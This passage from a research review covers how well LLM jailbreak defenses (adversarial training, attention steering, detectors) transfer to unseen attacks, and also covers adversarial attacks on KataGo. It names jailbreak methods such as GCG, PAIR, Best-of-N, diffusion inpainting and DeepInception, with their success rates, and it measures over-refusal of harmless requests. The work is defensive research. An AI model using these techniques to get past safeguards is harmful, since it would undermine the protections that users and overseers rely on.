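The resulting method is distributional adversarial training, or DAT. The diffusion model generates 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful request in HarmBench's training set. Hu and colleagues run these on the model they want to protect, grade the responses and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each type, or 1,600 in total.

They then apply an existing method, continuous adversarial training, to these prompts. The attacker's step shifts each prompt's embeddings to increase

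log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ)

where p is the probability the model gives to a response, y is the harmful response and r a refusal. The defender's step changes the model's parameters to decrease it. A further term penalizes the model for drifting from its original answers in ordinary conversations.

DAT and four earlier defenses were tested on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark. The first of the four, continuous adversarial training on its own, uses a fixed set of prompts. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead of the embeddings. Circuit breakers redirect the internal states that lead to harmful answers. MixAT combines embedding shifts with actual attack prompts.

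There were five attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to optimize a suffix, and PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt up to 20 times. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of the request with random capitals, altered characters and shuffled letters inside words. "Repeated" asks the plain request 1,000 times. Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion model. A request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. These are the attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta:

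| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without shifts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
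| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

The four earlier defenses reduced inpainting's success rate from 98% to between 77% and 94%, which is weak positive transfer. With 100 requests, chance could explain the drop to 94%, but hardly the drop to 77%. But the comparison could not have revealed much negative transfer, because a success rate of 98% can rise by only two percentage points.

The same defenses worked much better against PAIR, which also rewrites requests in ordinary language. They cut PAIR's success rate from 30% to between 3% and 15%. MixAT's 3% may partly reflect its training on paraphrased requests. But continuous and latent adversarial training don't rely on rewritten prompts, and both still cut PAIR's success rate by at least half. A general weakness to rewording therefore can't fully explain why inpainting succeeds.

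The number of attempts may partly explain why continuous adversarial training lowered the inpainting attack's success rate by only ten points, from 98% to 88% over 1,024 attempts. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, those rates would correspond to 0.38% and 0.21% per prompt, so the training would have nearly halved each prompt's chance. Real prompts surely vary more, so success rates per prompt would show the amount of transfer more clearly. An attacker with time for 1,024 attempts would still succeed on most requests.

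DAT trains on prompts from the same method that the inpainting attack uses, so its 32% isn't a result on a held-out attack, even though the harmful requests in the test were different. The figure still shows that the model can learn to resist inpainting, so the earlier defenses failed because their training didn't transfer to it.

On Llama 3, DAT did about as well as continuous adversarial training against the other four attacks. The results on Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, showed more sign of a wider benefit. PAIR succeeded on 14 of 100 requests with continuous adversarial training and none with DAT, while Best-of-N's success rate fell from 11% to 2%. Inpainting succeeded 14% of the time with DAT, 92% with continuous adversarial training and 75% with MixAT.

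Transfer was also weak in the opposite direction. Training only on diffusion prompts, without embedding shifts, cut inpainting's success rate to 23% but left Best-of-N's at 88%. Each kind of training alone left one of these attacks largely effective, while DAT, which combines them, reduced the success of both.

### How many examples, and which ones?

After training on a single diffusion prompt for each type of harmful request, inpainting succeeded 54% of the time, already well below the rates for the earlier defenses. With 16 prompts for each type, it succeeded 22% of the time. (The main experiment's 32% comes from a separate comparison.) All these runs started from the original model, so they can't show whether earlier training on other attacks would have slowed the learning.

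The training prompts also had to be effective. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the best 16 of the 1,000 prompts for each type of request and another on the worst 16, and adjusted both to comply with harmless requests equally often. Inpainting succeeded 22% of the time against the first model and 61% against the second. Training on one effective prompt for each type of request protected a model better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

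This affects how developers should collect attacks. Ineffective prompts add variety to a training set, but the model already refuses them, so it has little to learn from them. Hu and colleagues instead explain the difference by how well the prompts represent natural jailbreaks. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because it selects prompts by whether they work.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

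A model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks, so a defense's success rates mean little without its effect on harmless requests. Hu and colleagues measured this effect with XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, such as questions about "killing" a computer process. The undefended Llama 3 complied with 66.0% of them, while the versions trained with DAT and with continuous adversarial training each complied with 46.4%. On this model, DAT therefore gave more protection than continuous adversarial training without refusing more of these harmless requests.

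On Qwen2.5, compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with DAT, 54.4% with continuous adversarial training, and 38.8% with MixAT. Circuit breakers kept compliance at 67.2% on Llama 3, but their training data included XSTest. Llama 3's scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed, while DAT lowered Qwen2.5's scores on two sets of science questions by about four points.

A developer can adjust this trade-off by changing how strong the training is. When DAT was tuned to keep compliance close to the original model's, resistance to inpainting was about the same as with earlier adversarial training methods, so a developer who can't accept many extra refusals shouldn't expect the 32% in the table. DAT is still an improvement, because models trained with the earlier methods refused more harmless requests for the same protection.

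### Training on a single kind of attack

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, report much stronger transfer. Their defense leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. It learns to turn up or down the outputs of about 20% of its attention heads, the components that carry information between words. For each selected head and each word, the output is multiplied by

α = exp[ ln 5 · tanh( q·w/√d + b ) ]

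Here q is a normalized list of d numbers that the head computes from the word and its context, and w and b are learned. The factor α lies between 1/5 and 5. The training set has 30 examples: 15 harmful prompts with refusals and 15 harmless prompts with the model's own answers.

In one experiment, Obidov and colleagues trained versions of five models with 15 harmful prompts from a single category, then tested them on nine categories of harmful prompt. On average, the versions trained on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44% of the test prompts, those trained on human-written jailbreaks rejected 98.32%, and those trained on GCG suffixes rejected 97.18%. Training on a mixture of all three categories gave 96.58%.

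These averages overstate how much resistance the training added, since the undefended models already rejected about 71%. They also include many attacks closely related to GCG. Five of the six categories outside the training mixture are strings that an algorithm optimizes using the model's gradients, and one of them is a version of GCG. The automated attacks all date from 2019 to 2023. The results for the categories that differ most from one another are therefore the most informative. The next table gives rejection rates averaged over the five models.

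| Harmful prompts in training | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Plain harmful requests | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| GCG suffixes | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% |

Training on GCG suffixes transferred strongly to PAIR prompts, raising their rejection rate from 48.9% to 92.3%, although the two attacks have little in common.

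The row for plain requests shows that training on prompts with no jailbreak worked about as well as training on GCG suffixes. One possible explanation is that AttentionSwitch makes the model act more readily on signs of harm it already detects, whatever surrounds the request, rather than teaching it much about attacks. Single-category training only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests with alarming wording, from about 9% without the defense to 10 to 11%.

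Plain-request training is also a good control for negative transfer, because it uses the same method and number of examples without showing the model any jailbreak. Compared with this control, models trained on GCG rejected human-written jailbreaks 0.7 points less often and PAIR prompts 1.5 points less often. With 1,175 test prompts in each category, each difference has a standard error of about one point, so there is no good evidence that training on suffixes made the models worse at resisting other attacks.

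The choice of examples can matter more than these differences. On DeepSeek's 7B model, the defense trained on a mixed set that included human-written jailbreaks rejected only 72.8% of new human-written jailbreaks, compared with 89.8% after training on GCG suffixes alone and 93.2% after training on plain requests. OpenChat, another of the five models, showed the same odd pattern. The five human-written jailbreaks in the mixed set may have been too few to teach that category, while leaving fewer examples of anything else. Repeating the experiment with different sets of 15 harmful examples would show how far to trust any single comparison.

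Obidov and colleagues also ran an adaptive test in which, unlike in the nine-category test, GCG and PAIR could work against the defended model directly. They trained the defense for this test on plain requests, so the results are comparable with the second row of the table. Rejection fell from 95.6% to 88.9% for GCG and from 93.8% to 81.5% for PAIR, which means that adapting to the defense more than doubled GCG's success rate and tripled PAIR's. The worst case was GCG on DeepSeek's model, where 28.5% of attacks succeeded. The defended models were still much safer than the undefended ones, which rejected only 59% of these attacks on average.

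AttentionSwitch's results don't contradict those of Hu and colleagues, who gave the attacker far more attempts. A model that rejects 98% of prompts can still fail on nearly every request if an attacker tries 1,024 different prompts for each. Nobody seems to have tested AttentionSwitch against inpainting, which would be the obvious way to check whether its robustness also transfers to newer attacks.

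A model can also reach a high rejection rate by refusing indiscriminately. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples gave an average rejection rate of 96.14%, almost as high as AttentionSwitch's, but the models then answered only 24.64% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 97.68% for AttentionSwitch's models.

### From short suffixes to longer ones

New attacks are often variations on old ones, and adversarial training does better against these. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on short adversarial suffixes can resist long ones. Long suffixes give an attacker more tokens to adjust, but finding them during training takes more memory and time.

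Their theory uses a simplified model with a single attention layer. It sees solved examples of a linear regression problem and must predict the answer to another. The attacker appends M further examples and may alter each by a limited amount. If training uses M_train such examples and the attack uses M_test, the error under attack is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of features in each example and N is the number of unaltered examples. Only the last term depends on the lengths. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps this term the same, because 4² = 2⁴. The training length therefore needs to grow only with the square root of the attack length.

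The result assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt, and it gives an upper limit on the error of a very simple model rather than a chatbot. Fu and colleagues therefore trained five chat models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens (words or word fragments) and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. When GCG was also the test attack, its success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, consistent with the theory.

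The pattern was less consistent for other ways of finding a suffix. On Llama 3 8B, the correlation between this ratio and the success rate was 0.76 for GCG, but 0.26 for BEAST, which doesn't use gradients, and 0.0 for GCQ. Even so, BEAST and GCQ succeeded no more than half the time after training. Two other suffix attacks nearly always failed against the trained models, so suffix length made little difference.

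Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't use suffixes. PAIR rewrites the request, while DeepInception hides it in nested layers of fiction. These are the success rates for two of the models:

| Suffix length in training | PAIR on Vicuna | PAIR on Qwen2.5 | DeepInception on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% | 39% |
| 10 tokens | 48% | 17% | 15% |
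| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% | 0% |

Suffix training protected models against both PAIR and DeepInception, though DeepInception looks nothing like a suffix. Longer training suffixes gave no further protection against PAIR but stopped DeepInception completely. One possible reason is that DeepInception uses a fixed template that a model can easily learn to reject, whereas PAIR changes its prompt whenever the model refuses. If so, the trained models may also refuse harmless stories in the same template. Their answers to ordinary instructions got somewhat worse, but that test doesn't measure how they respond to harmless fiction.

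PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5 rose from 17% to 26% as the training suffixes grew from 10 to 50 tokens. This resembles the image experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which heavier training on one attack reduced protection against others. But chance could easily explain the nine-point difference on Qwen2.5, and both rates are far below the 71% for the model without adversarial training.

### Larger models and attacks in other positions

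In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are better at transferring their training to unfamiliar attacks. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, judging film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two conversations. It is easy to tell when an attack on a classifier has succeeded, because the attack must change a correct answer into a wrong one. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

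Each round of adversarial training ran GCG on the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness.

GCG training also protected models of every size against BEAST, which was the weaker attack in these tests. Protection against BEAST improved in proportion to protection against GCG, and size gave no extra advantage. Small models gained more than larger ones when the training attack was weak and the test attack was strong. After training on random suffixes, GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models start out so vulnerable that a simple rule about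 strange prompt endings helps them, whereas larger models need harder examples to improve.

Model size mattered most when the adversarial text appeared in a new position. During training, the text always came at the end of the prompt. When GCG instead inserted it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When GCG put it at the beginning, training on suffixes did not reliably protect a model of any size.

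The search algorithm was the same in all three positions, so the attacks would count as a single family under most classification schemes. A developer who sorted attacks by family would expect protection against suffixes to cover prefixes too. A plausible explanation for the failure is that the models learned to discount odd text near the end of a prompt, and that larger models learned a somewhat broader version of this rule. But the prefix results come from a single run. Prefixes could also be harder to defend against, since Howe and colleagues didn't train a model on prefix attacks for comparison.

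Transfer also depended on the task. After suffix training, Qwen2.5 models of every size tested resisted the moved attack on the spam task, but the smallest, with half a billion parameters, did not resist it on the harder task of choosing the less harmful conversation. This suggests that a model's ability at the task affects transfer, and that its number of parameters is only a rough guide.

The attacker kept an advantage at every model size tested. For a model of a given size, if the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than twice as much computing power as before. Extra training helped the defender even less when the attack differed from the one used in training. The balance shifted toward the defender as models grew, so attacking much larger models might eventually take more computing power than defending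 them, but the models tested were far below that size.

### Negative transfer in ranking models

The chat-model experiments above show few signs of negative transfer, but Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found some in models that score text. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, they trained three kinds of model: retrievers, which search a collection for relevant passages; rerankers, which put the results in order; and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. An attacker tries to make these models score a bad text higher than it deserves.

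The attacks either edited words in a text or inserted new material into it. Training rerankers against insertions reduced the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%. But after this training, an attack that uses the model's gradients to swap words needed an average of 52 edits instead of 62, and its success rate rose from 97.9% to 100%. Training rerankers against typos and shuffled words raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%, and this rate tended to be higher when the training was stronger.

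These effects are small, and Tamber and colleagues tested only improvements for statistical significance, not losses. The effects also didn't appear in every kind of model. In reward models, training against insertions made the word-swapping attack harder, increasing the average number of edits from 94 to 142. The same pair of attacks can therefore show positive transfer in one model and slightly negative transfer in another.

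Training a reranker on typos, word swaps, insertions and shifts in the embeddings together avoided the losses. Only 0.32% of inserted sentences succeeded against it, and the word-swapping attack needed an average of 151 edits. A reranker trained on word swaps alone resisted that attack better, requiring 178 edits, but it had almost no protection against inserted sentences.

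## How fast do jailbreak detectors go out of date?

Detectors provide the clearest evidence of how defenses age, because researchers can train one on a given month's jailbreaks and test it on those from later months. In the most detailed such study, a detector slowly got worse as familiar jailbreaks evolved, and it missed most attacks of an entirely different kind. Neither result shows that training on the earlier jailbreaks biased the detector.

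### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from a public chatbot's logs. About 900 of the jailbreaks, and their dates, came from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

The dates of the other 3,000 are simulated. Piet and colleagues drew these 3,000 from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they picked ten prompts at random, with about half the picks weighted toward prompts with the most votes, which a novice would probably find first, and the rest toward prompts gaining votes fastest. The measured rate of aging therefore depends partly on how well this simulation matches what people used. The dataset also covers only reusable, human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message, and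 it assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

The detector was a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the first month of data. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

A developer could keep a detector current by having people label every new prompt, but this would be very expensive. Piet and colleagues instead tried self-training, which needs no human labels after the first month. Each week, the current detector labels all the new prompts. The developer assumes that these labels are right and trains a new detector on everything collected so far.

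Over the whole period, self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, while false positives stayed at 0.1%. Retraining on correct labels did no better. Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector's confidence fell a little on each new variant, but it still labeled nearly all of them correctly, and training on those labels prepared it better for the next ones.

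Self-training worked less well when the first detector had only one week of labeled data. This table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Training after the first week | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| On the detector's own labels | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| On correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Here self-training did slightly worse than no retraining at all, though these are single runs and the differences are small. (At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training still helped, raising the share caught from 95.5% to 97.3%.)

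A detector that starts with too few examples mislabels some prompts, and its successors train on those wrong labels. This is the closest thing in the study to a lasting effect of first exposures, but the damage comes from the wrong labels, not from a reduced ability to learn. With correct labels, detectors caught 99.8% of jailbreaks whether they had started with a week or a month of data.

### Attacks unlike anything in training

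Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on GCG, which optimizes suffixes, and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from its data. The detector caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful responses and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Meta's Llama Guard detector, which caught 72% of plain harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests after encoding.

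Self-training could make this worse. A detector that misses a new attack labels it harmless, so the next detector, trained on that label, would learn to let the attack through. That would be a real bias created by earlier training, but Piet and colleagues only measured how many of the new attacks the detector caught and didn't continue self-training on them.

Their second method, active monitoring, detects jailbreaks by their effect. When a model gives a harmful response, a language model separates the prompt into the harmful request and the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text. If the responses cover at least five different kinds of harm, the text is probably a reusable jailbreak.

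Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It needs no training on past jailbreaks beyond a few examples of how to separate a prompt, so old attacks are unlikely to bias it. But it can't detect an attack until the attack has worked at least once, and it often failed to separate prompts that contained gibberish. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate and was less accurate than the self-trained detector.

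Another approach is to look for signs that a new attack method has appeared. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare the model's internal representation of each attack prompt with those from known sources, meaning known attack methods used on that model. For each source k, they compute p_k(x), roughly the share of that source's prompts that are at least as unusual for it as the new prompt x. They then calculate

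C = min over k of [ average of −log p_k(x) over the last ten prompts ]

C is large only if every known source fits the recent prompts poorly. The method raises an alarm when C stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. This rule detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Adding either version to an existing detector stopped 7 to 10% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. The method works best when successive attack prompts come from the same source, which may not hold when many people attack a system at once.

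### Does aging mean bias?

A detector can get worse over time simply because new jailbreaks differ from the ones it was trained on. To show that the old jailbreaks biased it, researchers would have to compare it with a detector trained from scratch on recent jailbreaks alone.

Piet and colleagues made no such comparison. Their retrained detectors always learned from old and new data together, and the fixed detector's data was both older and smaller in quantity. The study shows that detectors go out of date, but it doesn't test for an order effect. Since the dataset is public and labeled by date, other researchers could test for one by training one detector on the months in order and another on the same months in reverse.

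Yang and colleagues updated a detector on ten attack types in turn, but their results don't settle the question either. They tested the detector on each attack type only right after training it on that type, so we can't tell from its near-perfect scores whether it later forgot the attack. They also didn't report its false positives, and a detector that flagged almost everything would score just as well.

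### A detector in daily use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for updating a detector sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats got past the detector, including jailbreak methods and harmful topics that its training hadn't covered. The system updated the detector to catch 14 of them, usually in 16 to 24 hours each. It expands about 30 examples of a threat into some 4,000 training examples. This is similar to rapid response, in which developers generate many variations of a few observed jailbreaks.

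For six of these threats, Ming and colleagues report an F1 score for each version of the detector, including versions that hadn't yet trained on the threat. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful. The threats are listed in the order the detector learned them.

| Threat | Original detector | Just before training on it | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
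| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on earlier threats slightly improved the detector's scores on later ones. The results can't show whether the order of training matters or whether earlier training slows later learning, because each version started from the same base model and trained on all the threats so far.

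One result does suggest bias. When the detector was learning to detect role-play attacks, an extra stage of reinforcement learning on all the threats it had trained on so far raised its score on each of them. But its score on the mathematical-symbol attack, which it hadn't yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This resembles the decline Kang and colleagues found when they trained image classifiers too heavily on one attack. However, a similar stage in the first round raised the score on an unseen threat by about two points, and neither comparison appears to have been repeated.

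The original detector was also biased against role-play. It caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. It was probably reacting to the role-play framing rather than the user's intent, as Maple and colleagues suspected of some chat models. Training on both harmful and harmless role-play cut the false positive rate to 1.7%.

### Testing on a dataset left out of training

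Researchers can estimate how a detector will handle unfamiliar attacks even without dates. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and harmless text. Fomin trained simple classifiers to recognize malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations.

Researchers usually train a classifier on part of every dataset and test it on the rest. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train it on all the datasets except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each dataset. Fomin compared the two methods using AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one.

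With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, so the classifier ranked 8.8% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from combining scores from separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ.

The drop also varied widely between datasets. For six datasets with their own test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points. Results differed greatly even between datasets of the same kind. When the tested dataset was left out of training, the classifier caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench.

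*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 15 defenses by IBM researchers, found smaller losses in some simple detectors. The researchers trained four of the detectors themselves: three fine-tuned small language models (DeBERTa, GPT-2 and BERT) and a random forest that uses only which words appear in a prompt. The table also includes two larger detectors trained by other teams. "Familiar" and "unfamiliar" are relative to the training data for IBM's four detectors.

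| Detector | Malicious prompts caught, familiar data | Malicious prompts caught, unfamiliar data | Share of flagged prompts that were malicious, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 68.8% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 47.1% |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | 98.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 45.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 91.6% | 94.4% | 39.8% |

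The GPT-2 detector had the highest F1 of all 15 defenses on unfamiliar data, ahead of much larger models. Unfamiliarity may not explain all of the losses in IBM's detectors, since Llama Guard 2, which IBM hadn't trained on the first set, also caught far fewer prompts in the second.

The results don't show that small detectors can handle new kinds of attack, because the unfamiliar data had only 376 malicious prompts, and many of them used personas and probably resembled jailbreaks in the training data. Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations: either public datasets already cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough for simple detectors to compete, or they are too limited to show the advantages of larger ones. The GCG and AutoDAN results favor the second explanation, because a detector with near-perfect scores on familiar jailbreaks missed most of these new attacks.

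### Shortcuts

A detector can do well on familiar datasets by recognizing where a prompt came from. Fomin trained another simple classifier to guess which of the 18 datasets a prompt belonged to. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector can classify a prompt by recognizing which dataset it came from. One harmless dataset consists of emails from the energy company Enron, which a detector can classify correctly just by their format. This shortcut wouldn't help it judge an attack hidden in a different kind of email. A detector that relies on such shortcuts is limited to attacks like those it was trained on, because it hasn't learned what makes a prompt an attack.

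To find shortcuts, Fomin split the activations into features that are each meant to represent one concept, and measured how much the detector's use of each feature depended on any single dataset:

r_j = min over i of [ w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j ]

Here w_j is the weight the detector gives feature j after training on all the datasets, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when training leaves out dataset i. If r_j is 0.9, the feature keeps at least 90% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted features with r_j below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this measure, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

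It is less clear that these shortcuts explain the poor results on new datasets. Removing all 14 of Llama's shortcut features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the information that best distinguished the datasets made the detector slightly worse, which suggests that some of that information helps it recognize attacks. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

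Fomin also ran a stricter test that left whole categories of attack out of the detector's training. One result looks like negative transfer, in which training on related attacks makes a detector worse at catching others. The detector caught 9.9 percentage points more of the attacks in a dataset of malicious emails when training left out two related datasets as well as the email one. In those two datasets, attackers hide instructions in emails, code, tables or the output of software tools.

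The evidence for this is thin. Every prompt in the email dataset is malicious, so a detector could improve on it just by flagging more prompts of every kind, and Fomin doesn't report the detector's false positives. Results on this dataset were unstable, ranging from 24% to 84% depending on which activations the detector used. Related data clearly helped with plain harmful requests, where leaving it out cut the share caught from 71.1% to 44.6%. Each detector learned from all its datasets at once, so even if the loss on malicious emails is real, training order can't have caused it.

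## What happens when the attacker retrains against the defense?

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to their detector, but a determined attacker can train against a finished defense until an attack works. The best record of this comes from the board game Go, where researchers beat a program, its developer patched it, and the researchers trained new attackers against the patched version. The patches stopped the known attacks, but retrained attackers kept winning, mostly with variants of the same attack.

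### Capturing the ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, each trying to control more of the board. Connected stones of one color form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how those moves might play out. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. The December 2023 version was already better than any human at 64 visits per move.

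In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and repeated the training, which produced what they call the cyclic attack.

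In this attack, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker can capture the whole ring in one move.

The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when it searched with ten million. The attacker is otherwise weak enough that human amateurs can beat it.

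KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a likely reason for the weakness in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Rings are very rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so the network evaluates them using patterns that hold for ordinary groups but fail for rings.

### Training on known positions

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this training reduced the original attacker's win rate to 0%. But when they retrained that attacker against the defended program, its win rate rose to 92%, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defended program.

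The contest went through several rounds:

| KataGo version | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no adversarial training | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic attacker retrained on this version | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic attacker retrained on this version | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
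| May 2024 | Cyclic attacker from the December 2023 round | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | "Gift" attacker from the December 2023 round | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic attacker retrained on this version | 4,096 | 75% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions to KataGo's training from the two attacks on the December 2023 version, and both attacks nearly stopped working. The next retrained attacker used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

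The 8% figure understates how much compute the attack took relative to the defense, because it is a share of all the compute used to train KataGo, most of which taught it ordinary Go. Between the start of adversarial training and May 2024, KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics card). If a few tenths of a percent of that went to the hand-written positions, the defense took only some tens of GPU-days. Retraining the attacker that beat the May 2024 version took 293 GPU-days, on top of the compute used to train earlier attackers.

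These rounds are also weak evidence that earlier training on rings did not slow later learning. The first patch took several hundred million training steps to have a large effect on the original attacker's win rate. After the February 2024 update, the existing cyclic attacker's win rate fell faster. But the network's design had changed in the meantime, and nobody trained a network without the first patch for comparison.

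### An attack without a ring

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. Most Go rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier board position. The attacker sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo could normally take a stone back, but here that would repeat an earlier position. The attacker thereby rescues a group that was effectively lost. KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as input, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake.

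Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early copy of the original attacker, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack, to encourage new strategies. The gift attack worked less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more.

This weakness would be evidence of bias if training on rings had created it. That seems unlikely, because Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. The question isn't settled, because Tseng and colleagues don't say whether any of those networks predate the adversarial training.

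### Nine rounds of mutual training

Each patch worked against the attack it was made for, so a developer might hope to find and patch every attack in advance. Tseng and colleagues tried this with iterated adversarial training, in which a program and an attacker take turns training against each other. They began with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the updated KataGo.

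With at least 16 visits per move, each new version usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. The older defenses probably lasted because the training data still included games from every previous round. Keeping those games has the same effect as the replay that preserved old defenses in the image experiments.

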